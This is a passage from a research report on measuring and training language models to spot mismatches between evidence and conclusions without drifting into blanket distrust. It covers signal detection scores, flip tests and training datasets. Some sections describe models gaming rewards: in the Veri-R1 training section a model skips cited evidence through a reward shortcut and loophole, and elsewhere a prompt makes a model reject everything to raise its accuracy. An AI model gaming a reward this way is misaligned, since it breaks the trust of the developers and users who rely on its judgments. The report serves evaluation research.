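| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.0% | 0.8% |

GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 were clearly more likely to call entertainment news fake. Claude and Gemini look much better, but Lai doesn't report how many fake articles those two models detected, and a model that called everything real would score zero in both columns. DeepSeek-V3.2 detected only 51.3% of the fake entertainment articles in a separate sample, so that tendency had not made it a good detector.

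Writing style doesn't seem to be the main cause. When Lai had 50 of the entertainment articles rewritten in the style of hard news, the share that GPT-5.2 called fake rose from 22% to 32%, while the share that DeepSeek called fake stayed at 10%. The rewriting also shortened the articles by 40% and removed many of the names, which may have made them less convincing. In a sample of 85 errors, the models' explanations often treated private events as impossible to verify, or entertainment journalism as inherently untrustworthy.

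A prompt that cast the model as an expert in checking entertainment news appeared to help DeepSeek-V3.2, correcting 77 of 155 errors without reducing the number of fake articles caught. But when Lai repeated the original prompt on 249 articles that DeepSeek had called fake, it changed its verdict on 94, so some of the 77 corrections would probably have happened without the expert prompt. A third run of the original prompt would have shown how many. In a small trial with GPT-5.2, the expert prompt corrected 3 errors and caused 7 new ones.

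Lai's task is closer to fact-checking than to finding a mismatch between evidence and framing, but a summarizer with the same habit would attach warnings to celebrity news and omit them from equally weak political reporting. Average scores would not show this unless the test included sound articles on many subjects.

### General distrust in people

Psychologists have met the same problem in teaching people to spot misinformation. Someone who rejects more false stories after a lesson may have become better at telling true from false, which is a gain in sensitivity. Or they may have only changed their threshold and believe less of everything, so they reject more true stories too.

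Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, used data from five earlier studies of the online games *Bad News* and *Go Viral!* to separate improved discrimination from a general increase in doubt. The games teach players common manipulation techniques by showing them weakened examples, an approach psychologists call inoculation. Where the true and false items were comparable, players did not get better at telling them apart, but rated all news as less true.

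Proponents of inoculation replied with a much larger analysis, *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026). It reanalyzed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos improved discrimination. According to Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, it also found no general shift toward distrust. Stafford finds the result persuasive but notes that all the data come from the proponents' own research group. If the group's experiments shared a flaw, such as false stories that are unrealistically easy to recognize, a larger sample would not fix it.

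Other interventions can cause distrust. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (2024), Hoes, Aitken and colleagues showed people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong two mock Facebook posts containing fact-checks, media-literacy tips or news coverage of misinformation. Each kind of post came in a standard version and a version meant to cause less distrust. Participants then rated three true and two false statements on a four-point scale.

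In the United States, fact-checks lowered belief in the false statements by 0.35 to 0.37 points. Four of the six kinds of post also lowered belief in the true statements, by 0.10 to 0.13 points. In Poland, four of the six lowered belief in the true statements by 0.13 to 0.16 points. None of the effects in Hong Kong were statistically significant, and the effects in the United States were gone a week later.

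Standard media literacy tips on spotting fake news did not significantly lower belief in true statements in either the United States or Poland. Tips on spotting partisan bias, which the researchers had designed to avoid causing distrust, lowered belief in true statements in both countries and did not significantly reduce belief in false ones in either. The abstract states that all the interventions reduced belief in false information, but in Poland only the fact-checks did so.

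Some of this distrust may come from how researchers test people. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, warns that skepticism can rise because a study contains too many false items. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* cites an experiment in which *Bad News* raised the perceived reliability of true items when half the items were true, but not when most were false. An excess of false items can't explain Hoes and colleagues' results, since most of their statements were true. The choice of headlines can also matter. *Re-examining the bad news game*, a study of Indian participants, varied which headlines people saw before and after playing, and found no significant change in either their ability to tell true headlines from false ones or their general distrust.

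People and language models learn in very different ways, so these results are only a rough guide to training. They suggest that a warning about deception is a poor substitute for practice on both true and false examples. Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024) report in *Feedback exercises boost discernment of misinformation for gamified inoculation interventions* that players of inoculation games became better at telling true from false when the games included feedback exercises.

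## Scoring missed mismatches and false alarms together

A test that includes both slanted and sound sources can still reward a model for doubting everything, depending on how researchers score its answers.

### How suspicion raises a score

Recall is the share of real faults that a model reports, so a model can get perfect recall by reporting a fault in every source. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, also counts answers about sound sources. But if most of the sources in a test are faulty, a model can raise its accuracy too by reporting faults more readily.

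*SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether models can tell sound research proposals from weak ones. With a standard prompt, GPT-5.4-mini recognized 59.6% of the weak proposals and 59.7% of the sound ones. With an "aggressive" prompt it called every proposal weak, so the figures became 100% and 0%. The published rates imply 208 weak proposals and 119 sound ones, so the model's accuracy rose from about 60% to 64% even though it had stopped distinguishing between proposals.

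Averaging the two rates removes that incentive, since a model that rejects everything gets only 50%. But an average doesn't show which way a model errs. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares two open models on a test of when to use a software tool. The models had nearly equal averages, 0.65 and 0.64, but Gemma 2 9B rarely used the tool, even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini used it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have.

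Some studies of the game *Bad News* show the same problem. In *The Misinformation Susceptibility Test (MIST)*, players identified more fake headlines, but their distrust rose about as much, and their overall ability to tell true headlines from false ones did not significantly improve.

### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory, which comes from the psychology of perception, replaces the single score with two. Both are calculated from the hit rate *H*, the share of mismatched sources that a model flags, and the false-alarm rate *F*, the share of sound sources that it flags. The theory assumes that each source gives the model some amount of evidence for a mismatch, and that the model flags the source if this amount exceeds a threshold. It also assumes that the amounts form one bell curve for sound sources and another, with a higher average, for mismatched ones.

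Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the centers of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The threshold, *c*, is measured from the midpoint between them:

*d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −(z(*H*) + z(*F*)) / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. Half of the curve lies below its center, so z(0.50) is 0. About 84% lies below one standard deviation above the center, so z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1. A model that flags sound and mismatched sources equally often has a *d′* of 0. A positive *c* means the model is biased against flagging, and a negative *c* means it is biased toward flagging.

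*What's Left Unsaid?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested open models on the 1,000 news previews in the MM-Misleading test set, half of which give a misleading impression of the full article. The table shows the results for two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, each in an ordinary version and a reasoning version. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

| Model | *H* | *F* | Accuracy | *d′* | *c* |
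|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.68 | 1.44 | 0.92 |
| 8B, reasoning | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.70 | 1.02 | −0.04 |
| 235B | 0.76 | 0.04 | 0.86 | 2.46 | 0.52 |
| 235B, reasoning | 0.76 | 0.19 | 0.79 | 1.58 | 0.09 |

For the ordinary 8B model, z(0.42) is −0.20 and z(0.05) is −1.64, so *d′* is −0.20 + 1.64 = 1.44 and *c* is 1.84 / 2 = 0.92. For the reasoning version, z(0.71) is 0.55 and z(0.32) is −0.47, so *d′* is 1.02 and *c* is −0.04. By these measures, the reasoning version flags more previews but discriminates less well. Its accuracy is slightly higher only because the ordinary version's threshold is far from the midpoint. With a threshold at the midpoint, the ordinary version would get about 76% of the previews right.

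This comparison assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) found unequal widths when three small models answered trivia questions, with a ratio of narrower to wider between 0.52 and 0.84. Suppose the ordinary 8B model lowered its threshold until it flagged 32% of the sound previews, as the reasoning version does. If the curves are equally wide, the ordinary model would then catch 84% of the misleading previews, compared with the reasoning version's 71%. If the curve for misleading previews is wider, with a ratio of 0.6, it would catch only 69%. The ranking of the 8B models is therefore uncertain. The ranking of the larger pair doesn't depend on the widths, because both versions catch 76% and one raises almost five times as many false alarms.

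Researchers can avoid the assumption by asking the model to rate how likely a mismatch is in each source and applying many cut-offs to those ratings. The results give the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen mismatched source gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen sound one.

Dong and colleagues warn that the threshold *c*, when calculated from yes-or-no labels, depends on the mix of examples in a test, so it can't be compared across tests. It also reflects any preference a model has for a particular word. When they reversed their questions, so that "no" meant going ahead, four of the 16 models they tested turned out to be reluctant mainly because they favored the answer "no". A test of mismatches could likewise ask half the time whether the evidence supports the conclusion and half the time whether the conclusion goes too far.

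As another check, *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of whether models recognize AI-written text, varies the share of texts that the model is told come from an AI (20%, 50% or 80%). Changing the stated share should move the model's threshold but not its sensitivity, so a large change in *d′* would suggest that the theory fits the model badly.

### How many flags would be right

Half of the previews in MM-Misleading are misleading, but mismatches are probably rarer in ordinary reading. Suppose 100 of 1,000 sources are mismatched. The ordinary 235B model would flag 76 of those and 4% of the 900 sound sources, which is 36, so 76 of its 112 flags (68%) would be correct. The reasoning version would also flag 76 mismatched sources, but it would flag 19% of the sound ones, which is 171, so only 76 of its 247 flags (31%) would be correct.

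In general, if *p* is the share of sources with a mismatch, the share of flags that are right is

*pH* / (*pH* + (1 − *p*)*F*).

| Sources with a mismatch | 235B: flags that are right | 235B, reasoning: flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| One in two, as in the test | 95% | 80% |
| One in three | 90% | 67% |
| One in ten | 68% | 31% |
| Three in a hundred | 37% | 11% |

These figures are sensitive to small errors in *F*. The ordinary model's 4% is about 20 of the 500 sound previews, so chance alone could move the 68% to anywhere from about 58% to 76%.

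When mismatches are rare, a model that is reluctant to flag them may be better. According to the theory, the threshold with the fewest errors is ln((1 − *p*)/*p*) / *d′*. For the ordinary 8B model with one source in ten mismatched, that is ln 9 / 1.44, or about 1.5. Its actual threshold is 0.92, so it would make fewer errors if it flagged fewer sources. But this formula treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. For a user who considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold is 0.

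Some studies, including Zubeldia and colleagues' test of AI peer reviewers, use "false-positive rate" for the share of flags that are false, which is different from *F*. On unaltered machine learning papers in that test, GPT-5.5 raised fewer false flags with the long instructions (9 of 69 flags) than with the one-sentence request (12 of 131), but a larger share of its flags were false (13% compared with 9%). Across the leading systems, 67% of the flags about mathematics in these papers were clearly false, compared with 3% of those about general issues. A single rate for all kinds of mismatch could hide a similar difference.

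### Parts of a test for contrarian bias

A model may respond to a source's wording and ignore its evidence. A test can catch this by pairing each of two conclusions, one strong and one cautious, with both a strong and a weak result, so that each conclusion fits only one of the results. The table applies this to an imaginary drug trial, using confidence intervals for the hazard ratio.

| Conclusion | Interval of 0.60 to 0.85 | Interval of 0.74 to 1.14 |
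|---|---|---|
| The drug slows the cancer | Sound, though strongly worded | Overstated |
| The drug may slow the cancer | Understated | Sound |

A model that objects to confident language will flag the whole top row, and one that objects to weak results will flag the whole right-hand column. The understated case is especially useful because being more suspicious doesn't help a model get it right. A careful model would point out that the evidence is stronger than the conclusion suggests, while a contrarian one would add another doubt.

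*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) used similar look-alikes to test whether models notice when an answer cites an internet standard that a newer one has replaced. The look-alikes were correct answers that cited either the same old standard for a date when it was still in force, or an old standard that a newer one had updated but not replaced. In a pilot, one open model flagged almost every old citation regardless of the date, so it would have looked excellent if judged only by its catch rate.

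Strong wording affects how models judge news. In *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, four Chinese models rated headlines with a negative verb 0.33 to 1.06 points more misleading, on a five-point scale, than headlines about the same events without one. The study didn't establish whether the events justified the stronger verbs, so some of the increase may be correct. Twenty human raters showed a similar increase of 0.76 points. Emotional headlines also led the models to judge events as more severe, but supplying the article reduced this effect by 54% to 80%, so a test should include the full source.

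Grading mismatches by severity shows whether a model responds to the size of the problem, since a contrarian model would flag mild and severe cases at similar rates. *Recognizing Is Not Reversing* (2026) slants news reports to different degrees without changing their facts, and models from three families identified the direction of the slant more often as it grew stronger.

Each flag should also quote the conclusion and the evidence that undercuts it. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* counts an error as detected only if the review gives its location and nature, with a supporting quotation. Another model did the scoring, and a researcher who checked 63 of its verdicts agreed with 92%. A flag with the wrong reason should count as a miss if the source is mismatched, and as a false alarm if someone has confirmed that the source is sound. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), people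 reviewed 25 apparent false alarms and found that none were actually false alarms.

Finally, a test needs to measure *H* and *F* both with and without a request to look for flaws. In *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, o4-mini's *H* rose from 4.0% to 74.2% with such a request, but without false-alarm rates, we can't tell whether its judgment improved. If it wrongly objected to 0.1% of sound problems without the request and about 25% with it, a lower threshold for objecting would explain the whole gain. If the rate with the request were any lower than that, its sensitivity would have improved as well.

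### Flip tests

A flip test changes a text's stated author or funder but not the text itself. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, asked four models to rate their agreement with 4,800 short statements under ten attributions. All four agreed less when the statements were attributed to "a person from China". DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, gave one statement supporting Taiwan's independence 85% agreement when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to a person from China. Its explanation was that a Chinese author would be expected to take the opposite view.

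*Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) shows that the effect of a name also depends on the argument it is attached to. GPT-6 Sol rated the strength of a national-security argument at 0.36 out of 1 when it was attributed to the antiwar group CODEPINK and at 0.64 when it was attributed to the College Republicans. It rated a civil-rights argument at 0.74 for CODEPINK and 0.72 for the College Republicans. A general dislike of CODEPINK would have lowered both of its ratings, so the model may have been reacting to how well the group and the argument fit together. Flip tests should therefore use organizations that could plausibly have published the text, and pair each with several texts.

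Loi objects to the idea that a model should always ignore the source. When a reader can't verify a claim, it matters who makes it. An environmental group's statement that nuclear power has benefits is stronger evidence than the same statement from a power company. But Loi accepts that ignoring the source is appropriate when readers can inspect a claim directly. Readers can check directly whether a report's own figures support its headline, so the answer shouldn't change with the sponsor. The sponsor may still affect how far a reader trusts the figures.

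The test set needs both sound and mismatched texts from each political side or sponsor. If a model flags more of one party's mismatched reports, it may be better at reading them or harsher toward that party, and only the false-alarm rates on sound reports can show which. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political sides, but it varies the user's request, not the source's author. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* attributed papers to authors at prestigious or obscure institutions and found no significant effect on two older models' scores or error detection.

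No existing test seems to combine all of these elements. The table lists the closest ones.

| Element | Tests that include it | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs | Yun and colleagues; *RPCBench*; Shah and colleagues | Only the first uses slanted sources, and its pairs also differ in content |
| Sound but strongly worded sources | *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, in part | Doesn't establish which wording is justified |
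| Understated findings | Apparently none | |
| Flip tests | Germani and Spitale; Loi | Rate agreement or argument strength, not fit with evidence |
| Graded severity | MPI-SWS guide; *Recognizing Is Not Reversing* | The guide has no published dataset, and the other test grades slant |
| Quoted evidence | *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* | Asks for a peer review, not a summary |
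| Prompted and unprompted scores | *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* | Doesn't count false alarms |

### Forethought's proposals

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes public rankings of models by "epistemic virtue" in *Design Sketches* (2025). The tests would include flip tests on organizations and ideologies, similar tests on the user's own views, and checks of whether a model's stated probabilities are accurate. They would also penalize "hedging that hides commitments".

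That penalty stops a model from gaining credit by ending every summary with advice to interpret the findings with caution. A lenient grader might count this advice as a hit on a slanted source but not as a false alarm on a sound one. If the grader applies the same rule to both, the advice doesn't raise the score, because it appears equally often in each and *d′* is 0. The penalty is still useful for hedges that a model adds only to some sources. But it shouldn't discourage honest uncertainty such as "the trial does not show which drug is better", which can be checked against the evidence, unlike "some questions remain".

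Forethought also suggests a "pedantic mode", in which a grader lists every claim that a careful reader could attribute to the model and checks each one against sources. To catch a mismatch, the grader would have to check claims against the source's results and ignore its conclusion. Otherwise the claim "at least as effective" would pass, because the breast cancer abstract states it.

A related proposal, rhetoric highlighting, would mark misleading sentences as people read or write. The software would break a text into claims, fetch the passages the text cites, classify possible problems and choose which to show based on how severe, clear and repetitive they are. Forethought estimates that checking an hour's reading, or 600 sentences, would take about 3 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) and cost at least a dollar.

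False alarms could be a greater obstacle than cost. If nearly all of those sentences were sound and 4% of them were wrongly highlighted, the reader would see about 24 false alarms an hour. This is a reason to show only serious problems, although Forethought's stated aim is to flag "every minor issue". Flagging minor issues makes more sense in the version for writers, who know their own evidence and can quickly dismiss a mistaken flag.

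### When competent readers disagree

All of these scores need an answer key, but some sources don't have a clear answer. One expert may accept a trial report that calls a nonsignificant result "encouraging", while another considers it spin. People often disagree even about simpler material. For *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs*, Thorne, Glockner and colleagues (2021) asked crowd workers whether sections of Wikipedia articles supported or refuted a claim. For 6,248 sections, at least one worker chose "supported" and another "refuted". Agreement was low (a kappa of 0.36), though some of the disagreement was probably due to carelessness.

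Many datasets leave out disputed cases. MM-Misleading, for example, kept only previews that two models had labeled the same way. This makes the labels more reliable but the test easier than ordinary reading, so the hit rates calculated above are probably too high and the false-alarm rates too low.

Another option is to label disputed cases as such. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025) does this for sentences in summaries, and its annotators agreed fairly well (a kappa of 0.73) on which sentences were ambiguous. Annotators can also report when they are unsure. In *VeriTrail* (2025), agreement, measured on a similar scale, dropped to 0.38 on claims where at least one annotator reported being unsure, which suggests that these reports are an easy way to find the hard cases.

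Researchers can also score a model against the full spread of expert opinion. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) points out that scoring against the majority answer penalizes a model for well-judged uncertainty. One of its alternatives is a version of the Brier score, which for each source adds up

(*p*ₖ − *h*ₖ)²

over the possible answers *k*, where *p*ₖ is the probability that the model gives to an answer and *h*ₖ is the share of people who chose it. Suppose six of ten experts see a mismatch. A model that puts the probability at 60% has an error of 0. A model that is certain of a mismatch has an error of 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32, and one that is certain there is none has an error of 0.72.

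*Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) objects that measures of this kind show how well a model matches people's opinions, not whether it makes good decisions. A model that correctly puts the probability at 60% still has to decide whether a two-sentence summary should mention the problem, which depends on how much a miss or a false alarm would harm the reader.

The most workable approach is probably to calculate *d′* and *c* only from sources on which most experts agree, and to score the disputed ones separately. On a disputed source, only a confident verdict either way should count as an error, whether or not the model flags a mismatch. A summary could say that the authors call the result encouraging and that it was not statistically significant. Experts on both sides could accept that sentence, and readers could draw their own conclusions. Researchers should decide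 which sources are disputed before they test any model, so that nobody can reclassify a model's mistakes as matters of opinion.

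## Training experiments and the design of training data

Most papers on training experiments include too little information to show whether a model has become more sensitive to mismatches or has only lowered its threshold for reporting them. An experiment with news previews is an exception.

### Two readings of a news preview

Li and colleagues built MM-Misleading to train models as well as test them. Each example pairs a preview (a headline and a photo) with the full article. Li and colleagues took the articles from an existing collection, VisualNews, keeping those on ten topics, such as politics and the environment, and dropping simple announcements.

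GPT-4.1 labeled the previews in three steps. It wrote what a reader would conclude from the preview alone, then wrote a second interpretation based on the full article. It then compared the two and labeled the preview misleading if the article overturned the first impression, but not if the article only added detail. In one example, the headline is about Turkish soldiers standing guard in an Istanbul square. The preview suggests that the army is keeping order, but the article is about a failed military coup.

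Gemini 2.5 Pro labeled the same previews independently and agreed in just over 84% of cases. Li and colleagues dropped the rest. The dataset has 6,000 previews, 5,000 for training and 1,000 for testing. Three people checked the test labels and agreed with 94%, but they saw GPT-4.1's interpretations and verdict before giving their own, which may have swayed them.

Li and colleagues then trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model to create OMGuard. Training of this kind adjusts a model to reduce its loss, which is higher when the model assigns less probability to the target text. The training examples included both interpretations, but the loss covered only the verdict and the rationale, a short explanation of what the preview leaves out. The model therefore learned to use the interpretations but not to reproduce them. Li and colleagues left the interpretations out of the loss because a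 preview has many reasonable ones, and copying one would mostly teach a writing style. In use, OMGuard writes its own two interpretations before it judges the preview.

The table compares OMGuard with the untrained model and three alternatives. The last three columns are calculated from the published hit rate *H* and false-alarm rate *F*. *d′* is sensitivity and *c* is the threshold. The final column assumes that one source in ten is misleading.

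| What the loss covers | *H* | *F* | Accuracy | *d′* | *c* | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.68 | 1.44 | 0.92 | 48% |
| Verdict | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.84 | 2.15 | 0.40 | 54% |
| Rationale and verdict (OMGuard) | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.86 | 2.17 | −0.09 | 38% |
| Interpretations too, used in one pass | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.87 | 2.40 | 0.36 | 60% |
| Interpretations too, used in stages | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.78 | 2.23 | 0.94 | 76% |

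Training clearly improved the model's ability to tell misleading previews from sound ones. The four trained versions differ much less from one another than from the untrained model. With 500 previews of each kind, chance could move each *d′* by about 0.2 in either direction.

OMGuard catches more misleading previews than the model trained only on verdicts, but this could be because it has a lower threshold for flagging them. If the verdict-only model lowered its threshold to match, signal detection theory predicts that it would catch 88% of the misleading previews and wrongly flag 16% of the sound ones, the same rates as OMGuard. Li and colleagues instead suggest that the verdict-only model relies on superficial patterns, and that OMGuard catches more because it reasons better about what is missing.

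They also criticize the one-pass version as too cautious, although it has the highest accuracy. But among 1,000 sources, 100 of them misleading, it would catch 80 and raise 54 false alarms, while OMGuard would catch 88 and raise 144. OMGuard's separate stages also let an editor read the interpretations and see where a judgment went wrong.

The rationale matters most when the model has to correct the problem. Li and colleagues asked models to fix misleading headlines by adding at most three words. Models that had only the verdict that a headline was misleading, and not the reason, succeeded 17% of the time. OMGuard detected and fixed 75% of the cases, compared with about a quarter for the untrained model. These rates would probably be lower for ordinary headlines, because the test used only headlines that GPT-5 had already fixed. Still, a summarizer also has to explain a mismatch, so its training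 should cover the explanation.

The approach may also work without photos. A version that saw only the headline and article caught 82% of the misleading previews and wrongly flagged 9% of the sound ones. Li and colleagues conclude that images are essential, but these rates imply an overall accuracy of about 0.87, roughly the same as with images. (The same results list an accuracy of 0.67 for misleading previews, which doesn't fit the other figures, so one of them may be a mistake.)

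### Grading overstatement in research papers

MM-Misleading labels each preview as either misleading or not. In *RIGOURATE*, James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained models to rate overstatement on a scale from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated). They took 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions of 872 papers submitted to two leading machine learning conferences. To limit the effect of disagreement among reviewers, they used only papers whose reviewers had all given the same overall score.

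Eight open models picked out the claims and the evidence for each one by majority vote. Five of them could read figures and tables as well as text. Each model then scored how far each claim went beyond its evidence, and the average of these scores served as the answer key for the test papers.

The table shows how well three smaller models matched the key before and after training. The measure is the concordance correlation coefficient, which is 1 if two sets of scores are identical. It falls if a model ranks the claims differently or scores them all too high or too low.

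| Model | Untrained | Trained on text | Trained on text and images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.323 | 0.529 | 0.578 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 0.106 | 0.418 | 0.479 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 8B | 0.088 | 0.230 | 0.317 |

The trained Qwen model scored higher than the best models without this training, GPT-5-mini and the 34-billion-parameter Ovis2, which both scored 0.493. The answer key comes from a panel of other models, so the gain shows that a small model can learn to predict the panel's scores, which is useful only if the panel is right. Two researchers checked the panel on 30 claims, and the agreement was 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This result is encouraging but rests on very few claims.

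The trained model might also be responding to strong wording more than to evidence. Higher-scoring claims contained more words such as "fully" and "guaranteed". In a case study, James and colleagues reworded one claim several times without changing its evidence. The model gave 0.1 to a version that began "our observations suggest" and 0.85 to one that claimed to "formally prove" the result. Both scores are sensible, but a model that only counted confident words would rank the versions in the same order. Changing the evidence under a fixed claim and scoring claims with no evidence would help show whether the model is using the evidence.

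The scale also doesn't distinguish understated claims from accurate ones. Both would score 0, so training on these scores wouldn't teach a model to tell them apart.

### Whether peer reviews made the scores better or harsher

The panel scored each claim using the paper alone, then again with each peer review of the paper added. Seeing a review raised 51.0% of the scores and lowered 32.6%, and the average rose by 0.028. Whether a score rose or fell depended on its starting value.

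| Score without a review | Rose | Fell | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 to 0.3 | 73.0% | 16.2% | 10.8% |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 58.1% | 34.9% | 7.0% |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 22.3% | 41.1% | 36.7% |
| 0.7 to 1.0 | 11.7% | 79.3% | 9.0% |

Reviews raised low scores and lowered high ones, which James and colleagues describe as calibration. But regression to the mean would produce the same pattern even if the reviews contained no information. Scores vary by chance, so an unusually low one will tend to be higher the second time.

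Chance variation would leave the average about the same, however, so the rise of 0.028 suggests the reviews did make the models slightly harsher. The effect is small, less than a fifth of the best trained model's typical error. The added harshness may also be justified, since reviewers know their field and notice missing experiments. But their job is to find fault, and a complaint about a paper's novelty could make a model harsher toward every claim in it.

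The eight models agreed with one another more after reading the reviews. This doesn't show that the reviews improved their judgment, because reading the same mistaken review would also increase agreement. Researchers could test whether their judgment improved by having the models score the claims twice without a review and once with a review of a different paper, then comparing all the scores with human ratings.

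This matters for training because the students learned from every individual score. Each panel member scored each claim three times, for a total of about 25 scores per claim, and roughly two in three came from a model that had just read a review. Until people have checked which scores are better, a developer who wants to avoid contrarian bias should probably train on the scores based on the paper alone.

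### Small edits that change the right answer

A model can't learn to ignore evidence if the right answer changes whenever the evidence does. *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay, 2021) uses Wikipedia edits to build data with this property. When an editor corrects or updates a fact, the old and new sentences are almost identical but support different claims. For each edit, annotators wrote two claims where possible, one that only the old sentence supports and one that only the new sentence supports.

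The VitaminC dataset contains nearly 490,000 pairs of claims and evidence built from edits to sentences, about a third of them from edits that the annotators invented. One edit changed the reported sales of Toyota's Prius cars from 4.7 million to 5.264 million, so the claim that Prius sales were below 5 million is right according to the old sentence and wrong according to the new one. Each claim and each sentence appears with both labels, so a model has to compare the claim with the sentence.

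Schuster and colleagues first trained a small classifier on FEVER, the older Wikipedia dataset. When they swapped in evidence that should have changed its verdict, the verdict changed in only 56% of cases. Adding VitaminC to the training data raised this to 86% and lowered accuracy on FEVER by less than a percentage point. It also raised a larger classifier's accuracy from 73% to 81% on claims that other researchers had written to fool systems trained on FEVER.

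These models are very small by current standards, but researchers still use the data. *R2VC* (2026) uses VitaminC to train a fact-checker that outputs its confidence and can decline to answer. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) combines claims from VitaminC or FEVER into groups of about 30 and tests whether recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6, can find the contradictions.

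Aarnes and Setty (2026), in *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, made the opposite change, editing the numbers in claims and leaving the evidence alone. In one example, a claim that American unemployment fell to 3.5% becomes a claim that it fell to six percent. They trained Qwen3 8B on unedited claims, and it accepted 96% of true claims but rejected only 9% of claims that an edit had made false. It had apparently learned to recognize plausible claims without checking the numbers. Adding edited claims to the training data raised the rejection rate from 9% to 98%.

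GPT-5.4 Pro, without any special training, rejected 74% of the edited claims. This comparison is a little unfair because some of the claims have "#" symbols in place of the number, and the dataset labels these false. GPT-5.4 Pro called only 17% of them false, which is defensible because a claim with a missing number is incomplete. Without these claims, its score would be about 87%, and the trained model's about 97%.

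Training on some kinds of edit didn't always teach models to catch others. When Aarnes and Setty left one kind out of the training data, the model caught 95% of changes from an exact number to a wrong range, but only 67% of the edits that inverted a number and 13% of those that masked it. Training data for mismatches should therefore cover each kind separately, since practice on exaggerated numbers may not teach a model to notice missing context.

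Average accuracy can also fail to show that a model is more easily misled by one style of writing. In *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, De Lima, Liu and Yang (2026) rewrote 191,817 claims in five styles, such as sensational or deferential to authority, without changing the facts. They trained models with a smaller penalty for accepting false claims in one of these styles. The models changed which false claims they accepted, but their overall accuracy stayed about the same.

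A developer could create such a weakness by accident, for example by using too few reliable labels for sensational stories. Wrong labels can do more damage. When De Lima and colleagues relabeled false claims in one style as true, the model began to accept too many claims in general. A developer could instead use the same dataset to train a model to give all six wordings of a claim the same verdict.

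### Rewards for citing the right evidence

Contrastive examples make the right verdict harder to guess, but a model can still reach it for a bad reason. Reinforcement learning lets developers reward the reason too. The model writes several answers, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

He, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Veri-R1*, used this method to train models that search for evidence and then judge a claim. If *E* is the set of passages in the answer key and *C* the set that the model cites, the reward is

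*R* = 2*vw* + |*C* ∩ *E*| / |*C* ∪ *E*| + *f*.

Here *v* is 1 if the verdict is correct and *f* is 1 if the answer is correctly formatted, and each is 0 otherwise. The fraction is the number of passages that appear in both sets divided by the number that appear in at least one. The weight *w* is 1 if the model cites all of the passages in *E*, 0.5 if it cites more than half but not all, and 0 otherwise.

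For the breast cancer abstract, *E* would contain the phrase "at least as effective" and the confidence interval. A model that reports the mismatch and cites both, plus one irrelevant sentence, gets 2 + 2/3 + 1, or about 3.67. A model that reports the mismatch but cites only the phrase gets 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, because *w* is 0 unless the model finds more than half of the evidence.

After this training, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model got both the verdict and the evidence right for 49% of FEVER claims, up from 19%, and for 39% of SciFact claims, up from 23%. Neither dataset was part of the training. Verdicts alone improved less, from 63% to 70% correct on FEVER and from 54% to 63% on SciFact, which means that much of the gain came from citing better evidence. Training the same model to imitate GPT-4o's reasoning raised the share of claims with both parts right to only 20% on FEVER and 24% on SciFact.

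He et al. also removed parts of the reward. Without the fraction for evidence, the model's citations improved for about 40 training steps and then got worse. Without the weight *w*, the Qwen model increasingly skipped some of the evidence after about 60 steps, apparently because it had found a shortcut to the right verdict.

The reward has a loophole, though, because *w* is always 1 for claims whose correct label is "not enough information", which may have no evidence to cite. More than half of the improvement on SciFact came from these claims, where the share of fully correct answers rose from 64% to 90%. For supported claims, it rose only from 2% to 11%. FEVER showed the opposite pattern, so the loophole doesn't explain the whole result. But a reward for finding mismatches would have the same loophole, since a model can judge a source sound without quoting it.

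### How much to reward silence

A model that learns to add warnings must also learn when not to add them. Researchers have tried rewarding this in a related task, in which a model marks the words in a generated text that the text's source doesn't support. *SOPO* (2026) describes a reward of 1 for marking nothing when the text has no errors. When there are errors, the reward depends on how closely the marked words match the unsupported ones. According to *SOPO*, an earlier method using this kind of reward needed a correction because the reward was unbalanced.

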